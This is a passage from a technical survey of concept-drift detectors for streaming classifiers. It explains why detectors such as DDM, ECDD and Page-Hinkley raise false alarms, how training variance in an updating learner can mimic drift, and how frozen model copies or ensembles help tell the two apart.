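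The change point model that Ackerman and colleagues recommend controls the same quantity. Its threshold rises as data accumulate, so that at each step the chance of a false alarm, given none so far, is exactly α. With α often set to 0.05, a false alarm would come every 20 steps on average. Ackerman and colleagues describe this as keeping the false-alarm probability below α, which is true of each step but not of the whole stream.

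### A baseline that was partly luck

DDM compares the current error rate with the lowest error rate it has recorded. That minimum is partly due to chance, so a later return to the normal error rate looks like a deterioration.

Suppose the spam filter's true error rate is 0.10, but it makes only one error in its first 50 messages, early on. The probability of so few errors is about 3%. DDM then stores a minimum rate of 0.02 with a standard deviation of 0.0198, which puts the drift level at 0.079. This level is below the true error rate, so an alarm is almost inevitable. If errors arrive at the expected rate from then on, the alarm comes about 39 messages later.

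If the filter classifies its first 31 messages correctly, the stored error rate and standard deviation are both zero. The drift level is then also zero, whatever multiplier the user has chosen, so the next error raises an alarm. This happens in about 4% of streams when the true error rate is 0.10, and in 20% when it is 0.05.

FHDDM has a similar weakness because it compares each window's accuracy with the highest so far. With a window of 100, δ = 0.001 and a true accuracy of 0.90, an alarm would require 29 errors in a window if the baseline were the true accuracy, and the probability of that is about 1 in 10 million. But after 100,000 messages, the best window has probably reached an accuracy of at least 0.98. With 0.98 as the baseline, 21 errors are enough, and the probability of that many in a new window is about 1 in 1,200.

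### How ECDD sets its control limit

ECDD compares recent errors with the average of all errors since the last restart, so its baseline is not a minimum that was low by chance. Ross and colleagues also calibrated its control limit L to a chosen average run length, the average number of examples between false alarms. Because L depends only on the estimated error rate, the same calibration should work with any learner.

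Without such calibration, the same setting can give different false alarm rates on different streams. Ross and colleagues tuned a rival detector to one false alarm per 600 examples on SINE, but the same setting gave one per 285 on GAUSS.

The table below gives the limits calculated from their printed polynomials. The last column shows how many false alarms Pears and colleagues counted when they ran ECDD on 200,000 simulated coin tosses. Their target run length was 1,000, which should have given about 200 false alarms.

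| True error rate | L for a run length of 100 | L for 400 | L for 1,000 | False alarms at target 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2.45 | 3.65 | 1.55 | 1,722 |
| 0.10 | 2.15 | 3.36 | 1.91 | 2,728 |
| 0.30 | 0.84 | 2.70 | 2.92 | 550 |
| 0.50 | −0.02 | 3.09 | −1.91 | 16,372 |

Pears and colleagues were puzzled by the dip in false alarms at an error rate of 0.30 and suggested that the original simulations might have been more precise there. The faulty polynomial for 1,000 is a more likely explanation, if their software used the printed coefficients. The limit it gives is highest near 0.30, where they counted the fewest false alarms. At 0.50 the limit is negative, which places the alarm level below the average error rate, and the detector raised an alarm about every 12 tosses.

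The polynomial for 400 is much better. In *CD-MOA*, Bifet, Read and colleagues (2013) tested it on simulated errors with a rate of 0.20 and measured 375 examples between false alarms. The polynomial still fails for very accurate learners. At an error rate of 0.01, L is 3.90 and the alarm level is about 0.14, but a single error always lifts the weighted average to at least 0.20. Every error therefore sets off an alarm once the estimated error rate has settled, so false alarms occur about once in 100 examples instead of once in 400.

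### Other detectors on simulated coin tosses

Coin tosses are the cleanest test of chance, because there is no learner whose accuracy could change. Bifet and colleagues ran six detectors on such streams, averaging over 100 runs at an error rate of 0.20:

| Detector | Average examples between false alarms | False alarms per million examples |
|---|---|---|
| ADWIN | 5,315,789 | 0.19 |
| Page-Hinkley | 3,884,615 | 0.26 |
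| DDM | 1,905,660 | 0.52 |
| CUSUM | 59,133 | 17 |
| EDDM | 37,146 | 27 |
| ECDD (target 400) | 375 | 2,669 |

ECDD comes last because the researchers set it to raise frequent false alarms, and they acknowledge that its target of 400 was very low compared with the other detectors. The result for Page-Hinkley also depends heavily on its settings. Bifet and colleagues used an alarm threshold of 50, whereas Pears and colleagues used 10, with a larger allowance. In 200,000 tosses, the Pears version raised about 27 false alarms at an error rate of 0.10 and about 190 at 0.30. ADWIN, at the lenient setting δ = 0.1, raised about four and six at the same error rates.

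DDM averaged one false alarm per 1.9 million tosses, but a user who has a short stream or frequently restarts the detector could see false alarms far more often. The published averages match a total of 101 million tosses, in which DDM raised 53 false alarms, or about one for every two runs. Those alarms are unlikely to be spread evenly, because DDM's running error rate is least stable at the beginning.

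### Stationary data with a real learner

Gama and colleagues tested DDM for false alarms on ADULT, a set of census records from a single point in time, where the concept should be stable. DDM never detected drift with a decision tree as the learner, and they took this as evidence that it is robust to false alarms. The evidence is weak because they report only one learner on one dataset, and a detector that raised a false alarm on half of all stationary streams would still have a 50% chance of passing such a test.

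Oda obtained a much worse result, with DDM at its default settings raising an alarm on 80% of runs on a stationary stream. The benchmark used an online logistic model and four kinds of stream (SEA, STAGGER, a change in the inputs alone, and the stationary stream), each 20,000 examples long and repeated with 10 random seeds. For the other detectors, Oda gives false-alarm rates over all four kinds of stream together. These were 100% for EDDM, 18% for ADWIN and 13% for Page-Hinkley, compared with 65% for DDM.

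Oda then tried to adjust each detector until it raised no false alarms on a separate set of stationary streams. No setting tried achieved this for DDM or EDDM. DDM may have failed partly because changing the multiplier has no effect on a stored minimum of zero. Page-Hinkley stopped raising false alarms only at a threshold where it also missed every SEA drift. ADWIN could meet the requirement, but it missed 60% of the SEA drifts, as it did at its default setting.

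This experiment does not isolate the effect of chance, because the logistic model was still training and its true error rate could change. It also does not show that training caused the extra alarms. Eight alarms in ten runs are compatible with a true alarm rate between about 44% and 97%, and the coin-toss results are compatible with an alarm rate of up to about 53% from chance alone. However, the error rate in the coin-toss runs may differ from that of Oda's model.

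*A comprehensive analysis of concept drift locality in data streams* (2023) found that, among the detectors that gave any false alarms on stationary streams, DDM and ADWIN gave the fewest, while ECDD, EDDM and STEPD (which compares recent accuracy with earlier accuracy) gave many. This seems to contradict Oda, but both findings can be true because they measure different things. A detector that raises one false alarm on most streams and no more after that has a low count of alarms but a high share of affected runs. The count matters to an operator who restarts the learner after every alarm, and the share to one who wants to know whether a particular stream has drifted at all.

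### Guarantees that hold at any time

Some newer methods keep the probability of a false alarm below a chosen limit however long they run. They treat monitoring as a series of bets against the claim that nothing has changed. If the claim is true, the bets are fair and the gambler's wealth, called a test martingale, is unlikely to grow large. Large wealth is therefore evidence of a change.

A gambler could bet that the spam filter's error rate has risen from 0.10 to 0.30. Each error multiplies the gambler's wealth by 0.30/0.10 = 3, and each correct prediction multiplies it by 0.70/0.90 ≈ 0.78. If the error rate is still 0.10, the average multiplier is exactly 1, so by Ville's inequality, the probability that wealth starting at 1 ever reaches c is at most 1/c. A system that raises an alarm when the wealth reaches 1,000 therefore has at most a 0.1% chance of ever raising a false one, even if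 it tests after every message.

*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to a deployed model without assuming a known error rate. The method ranks each new example by how unusual it is compared with earlier ones. If the examples are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, every rank is equally likely. The gambler bets that some ranks will be more common. A weighted version adjusts for mild changes in the inputs so that they don't trigger an alarm. Its guarantee depends on correct weights and on a further assumption that early versions of the paper left out by mistake.

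A lifetime guarantee can make detection very slow. In the spam example, if the drift starts at the first message, the gambler's wealth reaches the threshold of 1,000 times its starting value after about 45 messages. But if the drift starts after 1,000 ordinary messages, the gambler has already lost nearly everything and needs about 800 messages to reach the threshold. Prinster and colleagues reduce such losses by spreading the wealth over different bets, including not betting at all. Still, *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026) notes that controlling the probability of any false alarm often delays detection more than controlling the average run length.

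Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, take the second approach. In effect, a new gambler joins the game with one unit of money at every step. After τ steps the gamblers have brought in τ units, so if nothing has changed, their expected total wealth M is at most τ. An e-detector is any process that satisfies this condition at every possible stopping time:

E[M_τ] ≤ E[τ].

If the alarm sounds when M reaches 1/α, then M_τ is at least 1/α at the alarm, so the expected waiting time E[τ] must also be at least 1/α. This argument does not require independent errors or a simulation to find the threshold. A version similar to CUSUM resets the wealth to 1 before the next bet whenever it has fallen below 1. With a threshold of 1,000, this version detects the spam drift in about 45 messages, even after a long quiet period, and its average run length is at least 1,000.

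Shin and colleagues demonstrated the method on the points margins of the Cleveland Cavaliers basketball team. They assumed only that margins stayed within 80 points and that the team's average margin was at most −1 before any improvement. With a guaranteed average run length of 1,000 games, the detector signalled an improvement during the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James returned. According to *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022), e-detectors were the first methods with a provable average run length for many problems where the form of the distribution is unknown.

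As Oda explains, a lifetime guarantee covers only one monitoring segment, because the test restarts with new wealth after each alarm. If each segment has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in 20 segments can reach 64%. To keep the total below 5%, the system has to divide that 5% among all future segments, for example in proportion to 1/r² for segment r. The alarm threshold is then about 33 in the first segment and 3,290 in the tenth. For the spam filter's gambler, this increase raises the delay from about 23 messages to 53 when a drift immediately follows the restart. Restarts weaken a guarantee on the average run length less, because the minimum expected wait for a false alarm is the same after each restart.

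Oda also measured how much avoiding false alarms delays detection. A betting version of the paper's own monitor raised no false alarms and took 20% longer to detect drift than repeated testing without a correction. In a separate experiment on clear drifts, the valid method took 1.8 to 2.6 times as long.

In the same benchmark, a reimplementation of WATCH detected the abrupt STAGGER drifts within 34 to 51 examples. After calibration against false alarms, it missed three of five SEA drifts, and two of five new stationary streams still set off alarms at every threshold up to 10,000. Oda blames unstable estimates of the weights. These alarms don't contradict Ville's inequality, because the reimplementation used a CUSUM-style statistic, which guarantees only a minimum average wait before a false alarm. Even with perfect weights, a threshold of 10,000 would guarantee only that this average is at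 least half the length of each stream.

WATCH's guarantee also assumes a model trained beforehand on separate data. If the learner keeps updating, its scores can change over time even when the data do not, and the bets are no longer fair.

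## How training variance looks like drift

Error monitoring relies on the assumption that a learner's true error rate does not rise while the data stay the same. But a spam filter that updates after every message can get worse for several thousand messages without any change in the mail. In the error stream, these extra errors look the same as those that a new kind of spam would cause.

### Sampling noise and training variance

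Suppose someone stops updating the filter and tests it on two batches of 1,000 messages. It makes 92 errors on the first and 107 on the second. The filter is the same both times, so the difference is sampling noise, which comes from measuring an error rate on a limited number of examples. At a true error rate of 0.10, the measured rate has a standard deviation of 0.0095 with 1,000 messages and 0.00095 with 100,000.

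Now suppose the updates continue, and one copy of the filter is saved after message 5,000 and another after message 6,000. Both are scored on the same 100,000 new messages from an unchanged distribution. The first copy gets 10.0% wrong and the second gets 11.2% wrong. Sampling noise is far too small to explain that gap, so the filter itself must have got worse. This change in the filter's own error rate is training variance. Scoring the copies on more messages would measure the gap more precisely but wouldn't shrink it.

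A detector cannot make this comparison because each 0 or 1 in the error stream comes from a slightly different version of the learner.

Researchers often study training variance by training the same model several times with different random seeds. Differences between runs matter for false alarms only if similar differences arise within a run. If one seed produces a filter with a steady error rate of 9% and another produces one with a steady 11%, a detector has no reason to raise an alarm for either, but it may well raise one if a single filter goes from 9% to 11%.

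### Where the variation comes from

Naive Bayes has little training variance because it learns only by counting. After 10,000 messages, its counts are the same whatever order the messages came in, and the next message changes each estimated probability very little. Its true error rate can still rise slightly, but these changes shrink toward zero as the counts grow.

Online logistic regression and neural networks usually learn by stochastic gradient descent, which moves the weights a short step after each example. The learning rate η sets the length of the step. Each step is based on one example rather than the whole distribution, so once the weights are close to their best values, the steps point in largely random directions. If η is constant, the weights keep fluctuating around those values instead of converging.

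Pashakhanloo and Koulakov (2023), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent-Induced Drift of Representation in a Two-Layer Neural Network*, calculated how far the weights stray in a simple network that learns to reproduce its inputs. The network receives one example at a time from a fixed distribution. Many different sets of weights achieve the lowest possible loss, and the network wanders freely among them without getting any worse. When a step takes it away from all of these sets, later steps tend to bring it back. In a direction where the loss curves upward with strength λ, the deviation ρ from the best weights has a long-run variance of

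Var(ρ) = (η/2λ) · E[g²],

where g is the random part of the gradient in that direction.

Halving the learning rate therefore halves the variance, but it also makes each deviation last twice as long, because the average step removes a fraction ηλ of the deviation. With λ = 1 and E[g²] = 1, a learning rate of 0.01 gives deviations with a standard deviation of 0.07 that last about 100 examples. At a learning rate of 0.001, the standard deviation is 0.02 and the deviations last about 1,000 examples. The network in this analysis outputs numbers rather than class labels, so the formula can't be used to predict how much a classifier's error rate would change.

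Seeds and sample order matter most early in training. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) partly trained a neural network, copied it, and slightly changed the copy's weights. They then trained both networks on the same examples in the same order. Changing a single weight early in training was enough to send the two networks to different solutions, while the same change later had much less effect. The researchers trained all the networks to similar levels of performance, so the networks differed in what they learned, not in how often they were wrong. Still, the result suggests that restarting a network from random weights returns it to the phase where small changes have large effects.

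A Hoeffding tree changes abruptly when a leaf splits. Each new leaf starts with little evidence, so predictions for the examples that reach it can get worse until more arrive. According to Minato and colleagues, bursts of errors from such updates caused some of the trouble that detectors had with single trees on their synthetic streams.

The most abrupt change comes from replacing all or part of a trained learner. The replacement may eventually perform as well as the original, but at first it has seen too few examples to do so.

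### How much a wandering error rate adds

Suppose a detector compares the spam filter's error rate in each window of 1,000 messages with a known long-run rate of 0.10. The designer considers only sampling noise and puts the alarm limit three standard deviations above 0.10, at 0.1285. But the filter's true error rate also wanders around 0.10, with a standard deviation σ of 0.01. If it stays roughly constant within each window, the two sources of variation are independent and their variances add:

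total variance = p(1 − p)/n + σ² = 0.00009 + 0.0001 = 0.00019.

The total standard deviation is 0.0138, so the limit that should have been three standard deviations away is only 2.06 away. The chance of crossing it in any one window rises from 0.00135 to 0.0195. False alarms become about 14 times as frequent, even though the true error rate is usually within one percentage point of its average.

Longer windows make the mismatch worse, because they reduce sampling noise and leave the training variance as it was:

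| Messages per window | Sampling noise (standard deviation) | Total standard deviation | Messages per false alarm, steady learner | Messages per false alarm, wandering learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0300 | 0.0316 | 74,000 | 45,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.0095 | 0.0138 | 741,000 | 51,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.0030 | 0.0104 | 7,410,000 | 51,000 |

With a steady learner, going from windows of 100 to windows of 10,000 makes false alarms a hundred times rarer. With the wandering learner it makes almost no difference. (The last row assumes that the error rate wanders slowly enough to stay roughly constant over 10,000 messages.)

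Quality engineers know this problem from control charts, which are graphs with alarm limits and the ancestors of CUSUM and ECDD. *Prime Charts for Count Data with Very Large Subgroups*, a textbook chapter, illustrates it with 20 weeks of data on emergency patients in England's health service. Each week had between 266,000 and 296,000 visits, and staff saw about 95% of the patients within four hours. With so many visits, sampling noise has a standard deviation of only 0.04 percentage points. The weekly percentages ranged from 94.6% to 96.2%, and 16 of the 20 fall outside three-sigma limits based on sampling noise alone. With limits based on the actual differences between successive weeks, the same data show only ordinary variation.

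### Why slow wandering is worse

The calculation above assumed that the true error rate stays constant within a window. At the opposite extreme, suppose it jumped to a new random value before every message. Each message would still have a 10% chance of an error overall, independently of the others, so the errors would have the same distribution as with a steady filter, and a detector would raise no extra alarms.

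Training variance causes false alarms because its effects persist. If the filter is a little worse than usual now and will probably still be a little worse 500 messages from now, its errors are correlated, and the second premise of error monitoring fails along with the first. Montgomery and Mastrangelo, writing about industrial control charts in 1991, warned that this kind of correlation dramatically increases false alarms.

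*Max-EWMA Chart for Autocorrelated Processes (MEWMAP Chart)* (Thaga and Yadavalli, 2007) uses a model that fits the spam filter well. Each observation is the sum of a wandering mean and independent noise, and a fraction φ of the mean's deviation carries over from one observation to the next. The correlation between neighbouring observations is φψ, where ψ is the share of the total variance that comes from the wandering mean. For single messages, ψ is 0.0001/0.09, or about 0.001, so the correlation is at most about 0.001 and would be very hard to notice in the error stream.

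It adds up over long distances, however. Heinrichs (2023), in *Monitoring Machine Learning Models*, replaces the ordinary variance with the long-run variance, which also includes the covariance between results at every distance from each other. For the spam filter, this is

0.09 + 2 × 0.0001 × φ/(1 − φ).

If deviations last about 100 messages (φ = 0.99), the long-run variance is 0.11, not much more than the 0.09 of independent tosses. If they last about 1,000 messages (φ = 0.999), it is 0.29, more than three times as much. In windows of 1,000 messages, with the same three-sigma limit as before, the effect is as follows:

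| How long a deviation lasts | Standard deviation of a window's error rate | Frequency of false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| One message | 0.0095 | 1 window in 741 |
| About 100 messages | 0.0104 | 1 in 327 |
| About 1,000 messages | 0.0128 | 1 in 77 |
| Much longer than the window | 0.0138 | 1 in 51 |

The wandering is the same size in every row. A lower learning rate makes it smaller but slower, so false alarms fall less than would be expected from the drop in variance.

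Slow wandering also misleads a designer who measures the noise instead of calculating it. A common method estimates the standard deviation from the differences between neighbouring observations, and Thaga and Yadavalli point out that positive correlation makes traditional estimates of this kind much too low. In the spam example, if the error rate barely moves from one window to the next, the differences between windows are almost entirely sampling noise. The estimate is then about 0.0095, which gives the same overly tight limits as before.

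Detectors that accumulate excess errors have a similar weakness. If the filter's error rate is 0.11 instead of 0.10, a CUSUM test with an allowance of 0.005 adds an average of 0.005 to its total per message. After 5,000 messages, the total reaches an alarm threshold of 25, whereas after 500 it is only 2.5. An allowance of 0.05, as in the earlier CUSUM example, would keep the total from building up in either case, but the test would also miss any real drift that raised the error rate by less than five points.

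Detectors with a very short memory are much less affected by training variance. When the error rate is 0.10, the recent average in ECDD has a standard deviation of 0.10. If training variance makes the error rate wander with a standard deviation of 0.01, the standard deviation of the recent average increases by only half a percent.

### Needless replacements in an adaptive random forest

Minato and colleagues studied a learner that changes in response to its own false alarms. They added an external detector to an adaptive random forest of ten trees to monitor the errors of the whole forest. The trees' internal detectors were ADWINs, which checked for a change after every example in the main experiments.

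Frequent tests inside the forest lead to false alarms, and each of the ten trees can raise one. Minato and colleagues estimate that the forest needlessly replaced a tree about every 170 examples, which would mean roughly 70 needless replacements over the spam filter's stream of 12,000 messages. The estimate is approximate because it comes from streams with drifts too small to matter much, and the researchers acknowledge that they could not separate needless replacements from justified ones.

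If an internal detector's alarm follows soon after its warning, the replacement tree has trained on few examples and makes more errors than the one it replaced. On clean data, the other nine trees mostly outvote it, and they continue to learn. On noisy data, where votes are closer, one poor tree can change more of the forest's predictions. The resulting burst of errors may set off the external detector.

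The clearest case is a version of INSECTS with a single gradual drift. With a Page-Hinkley test as the external detector, a single Hoeffding tree produced 7 alarms and the adaptive random forest produced 86. At most one alarm in each case could be the correct detection, so over 90% of the difference cannot be due to finding the drift.

Chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap, because a Page-Hinkley test with fixed settings should raise fewer chance alarms when the error rate is lower. On the abrupt version of INSECTS, the forest's error rate was about 26%, compared with about 50% for a single tree. But the comparison does not prove that tree replacements caused the alarms. A forest differs from a single tree in other ways, and a more accurate learner might respond differently to the gradual drift itself. The Page-Hinkley test in River, the software library the researchers used, also raises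 alarms by default when the error rate falls. If the researchers kept that default, some of the 86 alarms could mark the forest's recovery from a burst rather than the burst itself.

There is also only one such stream. The single tree gives identical results on every run, so Minato and colleagues could not test whether the difference was statistically significant. They tried five other real-world streams. Another version of INSECTS showed a weaker effect in the same direction, and the other four, including three versions of a bank-fraud dataset, showed no clear advantage for the single tree.

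On synthetic streams the result was the opposite: the forest gave roughly half as many false alarms before the drift as the single tree. This makes sense because averaging ten trees smooths out the jumps of any one of them, so a forest has less training variance than a tree as long as its members stay in place. Needless replacements add some variance back. In support of this, a forest without internal detectors kept most of the reduction in false alarms on the same streams. Whether averaging or replacement has the larger effect seems to depend on how noisy the data are, but the evidence on noisy data comes mainly from that one INSECTS stream.

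### When one false alarm leads to another

In the forest, the external detector only raises an alarm. Many systems also restart the learner after an alarm, so one false alarm can cause another.

Suppose the spam filter's CUSUM test is set for an expected error rate of 0.10, with an allowance of 0.05 and a threshold of 10. A false alarm causes the system to restart the filter, and the untrained filter gets 30% of messages wrong for its first 300 messages. The CUSUM test can't distinguish this from a drift from 0.10 to 0.30, so it raises another alarm after about 67 messages. The system restarts the filter again, and the new one also gets only about 67 messages of training. Unless the system breaks this cycle, no filter trains long enough to bring its error rate down.

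The loop is less likely to start if the detector learns its baseline from the new filter. DDM clears its stored minimum at a restart, so the new filter's early errors raise the baseline as well as the current rate. But resetting the baseline doesn't help if the detector also reacts to improvement. If ADWIN restarts with the new filter, and the filter's error rate drops from 0.30 to 0.10 after 300 messages, the version of ADWIN based on Hoeffding's inequality signals a change about 435 messages after the drop. That signal can trigger another restart.

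Most loops would be less extreme. If each restart has a probability a of causing another false alarm before the learner has recovered, one initial false alarm leads to an average of

1 + a + a² + … = 1/(1 − a)

alarms in total. At a = 0.2 that is 1.25 alarms, at a = 0.5 it is 2, and at a = 0.9 it is 10. The alarms would come in clusters, which an operator could easily mistake for a period of rapid change in the data.

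Experiments have so far measured the harm from such restarts better than the loop itself. *Does Better Drift Detection Always Yield Better Models?* (2026) tested three learners that updated continually and restarted after every alarm: logistic regression, a Hoeffding tree, and a nearest-neighbour classifier, which predicts from the most similar recent examples. For each type of stream, the researchers generated 500 streams of 1,000 examples with one abrupt drift near the middle. Many false alarms increased the test-then-train error in nearly all cases. This confirms the first half of the loop, that needless restarts leave the learner worse off for a time, but it does not show how often the extra errors set off another alarm. Minato and colleagues worry about cascades of alarms and propose a waiting period after each one, but they have not tested it.

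### The same detector with different learners

If a detector's false alarms depended only on chance, its false-alarm rate would be about the same with any learner that had the same error rate. Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026), in *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?*, found very large differences between learners on a single stream, a version of SINE with gradual drifts. They paired three detectors with naive Bayes, a Hoeffding tree, and a Hoeffding adaptive tree, which can replace its own branches when they become inaccurate. The table gives the average number of examples between false alarms:

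| Detector | Naive Bayes | Hoeffding tree | Hoeffding adaptive tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADWIN | 9,728 | 6,846 | 4,365 |
| CUSUM | 91,195 | 70,801 | 28,891 |
| DDM | 238,456 | 1,408 | 23,130 |

DDM had the fewest false alarms of the three detectors with naive Bayes but the most with a Hoeffding tree, where they were about 170 times as frequent. The false alarm rates of ADWIN and CUSUM varied much less, by factors of about two and three.

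The table shows that DDM's false-alarm rate depends heavily on the learner. Training variance is one plausible reason, since naive Bayes changes smoothly and a Hoeffding tree changes in jumps. But these learners also differ in their error rates, in how fast they learn, and in how they recover from a drift. SINE has real drifts, and a Hoeffding tree that is still growing new branches long after a drift can produce alarms that count as false because they come too late. Averages like 238,456 may also be based on very few false alarms.

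DDM's design makes it unusually sensitive to small, lasting changes in a learner. Suppose the spam filter has a true error rate of 8% for its first 2,000 messages and 10% from then on, only because of its training. If errors arrive at the expected rate, DDM raises an alarm after about 5,800 more messages, because its baseline stays at the early low point while its estimate of the noise keeps shrinking. ADWIN at δ = 0.002 would normally never react to this change, because with only 2,000 older results to compare against, its threshold stays above two percentage points.

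This sensitivity helps explain why studies disagree about DDM. DDM raised very few false alarms on simulated coin tosses, which have no training variance, and none with Gama and colleagues' decision tree on census data. But it raised false alarms on most of Oda's stationary runs, where a logistic model was still learning. Minato and colleagues left DDM out of one of their comparisons because its default thresholds gave too many false alarms with both a Hoeffding tree and an adaptive random forest. Each of these results can be correct for its learner and data, so calling DDM "robust" or "unreliable" means little without specifying both.

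Iovine and colleagues similarly argue that researchers should first compare detectors on the errors of one standard, reproducible learner and only then vary the learner deliberately. They chose a simple classifier that counts the labels of recent examples in each cell of a grid. Using the same learner makes comparisons between detectors fairer, but a ranking obtained with this classifier may not hold for a learner with jumps as large as those of a Hoeffding tree.

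### Thin evidence on neural networks

Neural networks should be prone to this problem because they usually learn by stochastic gradient descent and are sensitive to small chance events early in training. But there is very little direct evidence that their training variance causes false drift alarms. Minato and colleagues leave streaming neural networks for future work, and Pashakhanloo and Koulakov analysed a linear network without a drift detector. The closest case is Oda's experiment, which used a drift detector with a logistic model trained by a gradient-based method. However, the model has no hidden layers, and the experiment did not separate training variance from chance.

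Research on continual learning, in which a network learns a sequence of tasks or datasets, offers some indirect evidence. Networks often get suddenly worse on earlier material when they start a new task, then recover most of the loss, a pattern called the stability gap. To test whether a change in the data explains the gap, *Chunking* (2023) divided data from a single distribution into 10 chunks and trained a network on one chunk at a time, measuring accuracy on separate examples after every update. All but one of its plots show sudden drops when the network moved to a new chunk, even though the distribution was the same. The paper suggests that unusually large updates at the start of a chunk overwrite some of what the network has learned.

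*Exploring the Stability Gap in Continual Learning* (2024) describes an earlier study that found a similar drop even when all the tasks came from the same distribution and the network trained on old and new examples together.

These drops are training variance in the strict sense, because the networks themselves got worse while the data stayed the same. They matter most for a system that collects labelled examples in chunks and retrains its network on each chunk in turn. A network that learns from each example once, as it arrives, has no chunk boundaries and may not have these drops.

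A drop is also more likely to trigger an alarm if the network makes many predictions before it recovers. In the CUSUM example, an increase in the error rate from 0.10 to 0.30 has to last about 67 messages to trigger an alarm. A network that recovers within 20 updates would not trigger one if it made one prediction per update, but it would if it classified 50 messages between updates. Neither continual-learning paper reports testing a drift detector, so it is unknown how often such alarms occur in practice.

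## Telling training variance from drift

Suppose the spam filter is an online logistic regression model with a true error rate of 10%. It receives an extremely long newsletter, of a kind that has always turned up once in every few thousand messages. The newsletter repeats some ordinary words hundreds of times, so training on it moves their weights much too far, and the filter's true error rate jumps to 18%. The detector raises an alarm. This is a false alarm for drift, because the messages still come from the same distribution, but it correctly indicates that the filter has got worse.

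The right response depends on the cause. After a real drift, old examples can be misleading, so operators usually train the filter on recent messages and may also try to find out what the spammers are doing. If a bad update caused the errors, the old examples are still as useful as before, and the operator can restore a copy of the filter saved before the update or wait for later updates to correct it.

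Mistaking a bad update for drift can do more harm than ignoring the alarm. If a restarted filter gets 30% of its first 300 messages wrong, the restart causes about 60 extra errors. If the damaged filter would have recovered within 500 messages, doing nothing would have caused at most about 40. Mistaking drift for a bad update is also harmful, because restoring an old copy brings back a filter that learned an outdated rule.

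Telling the two apart takes some measurement beyond the live filter's error stream.

### Scoring a frozen copy

An operator can save a copy of the filter, leave the copy un-updated, and have it classify every new message alongside the live filter. On a stationary stream, the copy's true error rate is constant, so any movement in its measured rate is sampling noise. This adds only one prediction per message and the memory for a second model.

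The comparison is fairly precise because both filters classify the same messages. Suppose that in 1,000 messages the live filter makes 140 errors and the copy makes 100, with 70 errors in common. The live filter alone is wrong on 70 messages and the copy alone on 30. If the two were equally good, each would be expected to account for about 50 of these 100 messages, with a standard deviation of 5, so the live filter's 70 is four standard deviations above the expected number. If each filter had classified a separate sample of 1,000 messages, the same error counts would be only 2.8 standard deviations apart.

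| Live filter | Frozen copy | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Worse | Steady | Training |
| Worse | Worse | A change in the data |
| Steady | Worse | A change in the data that the live filter has already learned to handle |

Heinrichs compared small neural networks on a simple two-class problem. After initial training on 1,000 examples, one network was frozen while another kept training, and both classified 2,000 further batches of 100 examples. On unchanging data, a CUSUM test on accuracy raised a false alarm in 5% of runs with the frozen network and 4% with the one that kept training. When the test monitored the networks' confidence in their predictions instead, it raised a false alarm in 5% of runs with the frozen network and 22% with the other. The accuracy of a batch of 100 has sampling noise of about 2.2 percentage points, which may have hidden small changes that were visible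 in the confidence scores. Continuous training therefore does not always add false alarms to error monitoring, though this comparison covered only small networks on an easy problem.

When both filters get worse, the operator still doesn't know what kind of drift has occurred. In the earlier example of virtual drift, where long messages become more common, a frozen copy would get worse along with the live filter. Checking the error rates for short and long messages separately would help, because neither rate would have changed.

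Retraining may also be useless when both get worse. In another of Heinrichs's experiments, the two classes gradually overlapped more, so that the best possible accuracy fell from 95% to 90%. The CUSUM test on accuracy raised an alarm in every run with both networks, but retraining could not have restored the lost accuracy because the best boundary between the classes had not moved.

The data can change even when a frozen copy's accuracy stays steady. Heinrichs also raised the share of one class from 50% to 90%. The frozen network was about equally accurate on both classes, so its accuracy barely changed, and the test raised an alarm in only 8% of runs. The network that kept training learned to favour the common class and became more accurate, which led to alarms in 68% of runs. If the balance then suddenly returned to 50%, this change in the data would lower an ideally adapted network's accuracy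 to about 91% until it readjusted, while an ideal frozen network would stay at 95%.

Frozen copies also go out of date. If the live filter keeps improving after the operator saves the copy, a bad update may only bring it back down to the copy's level, and comparing the two won't reveal the damage. A more recent copy avoids this, but one saved just after a bad update already includes the damage. Keeping several copies of different ages reduces both risks.

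With a recorded stream, researchers can replay the same examples with parts of the training switched off. Minato and colleagues did this to study how the adaptive random forest recovers from drift, starting each replay from the same state at the moment of a drift. One version made no updates, another updated its trees but never replaced them, a third could replace trees only at the first opportunity, and the last was the normal forest. The same method could test whether tree replacements caused the forest's 86 alarms on INSECTS, but Minato and colleagues do not report trying this.

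### Running several learners

Another approach is to train several filters, say ten, on the same stream with different random seeds. If one gets worse while the others stay steady, the cause is probably in its training. If all ten get worse together, a change in the data is more likely, although a single run of unusual messages could also have made them all worse.

Different seeds help only if they produce different learners. Naive Bayes and a plain Hoeffding tree have no random component, so ten copies of either trained on the same messages would be identical. Bagging makes the copies differ by giving each one its own random weighting of the examples. Kwok and colleagues found that neural networks starting from pre-trained weights are far less sensitive to small disturbances than those starting from random weights, so copies of one pre-trained network may remain very similar. However, they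 did not measure whether the networks' error rates rose and fell together, which is what matters here.

The operator can also combine the learners and monitor the errors of the combination. If each of M learners has a true error rate with variance σ², and the correlation between any two of them is ρ, their average error rate has a variance of

σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/M).

In the earlier example with windows of 1,000 messages, a filter whose error rate varied with a standard deviation of 0.01 raised about 14 times as many false alarms as the designer intended. With ten filters and a correlation of 0.2, the variance from training falls from 0.0001 to 0.000028. With the sampling variance of 0.00009 added, the total standard deviation is 0.0109. The alarm limit is then 2.62 standard deviations away instead of 2.06, and false alarms are only about 3 times as frequent as intended.

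Adding more filters would not help much, because averaging cannot remove the variation they share. Even with an unlimited number, false alarms would be about 2.5 times as frequent as intended. The correlation matters more. If it were 0.8, ten filters would still raise about 11 times the intended number of false alarms. These figures are approximate because they assume the combination's error rate behaves like the average of its members' rates, whereas a majority vote usually makes fewer errors than its average member.

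In tests on Minato and colleagues' synthetic streams, with 100 streams for each size of drift, a forest of ten trees raised roughly half as many false alarms before the drift as a single tree. This is the best evidence that combining learners helps. Lower training variance is a plausible reason, but the forest may also have made fewer errors overall, which would reduce chance alarms too. The ten trees were not independent, since they learned from the same stream and the software drew all their random weights from one generator.

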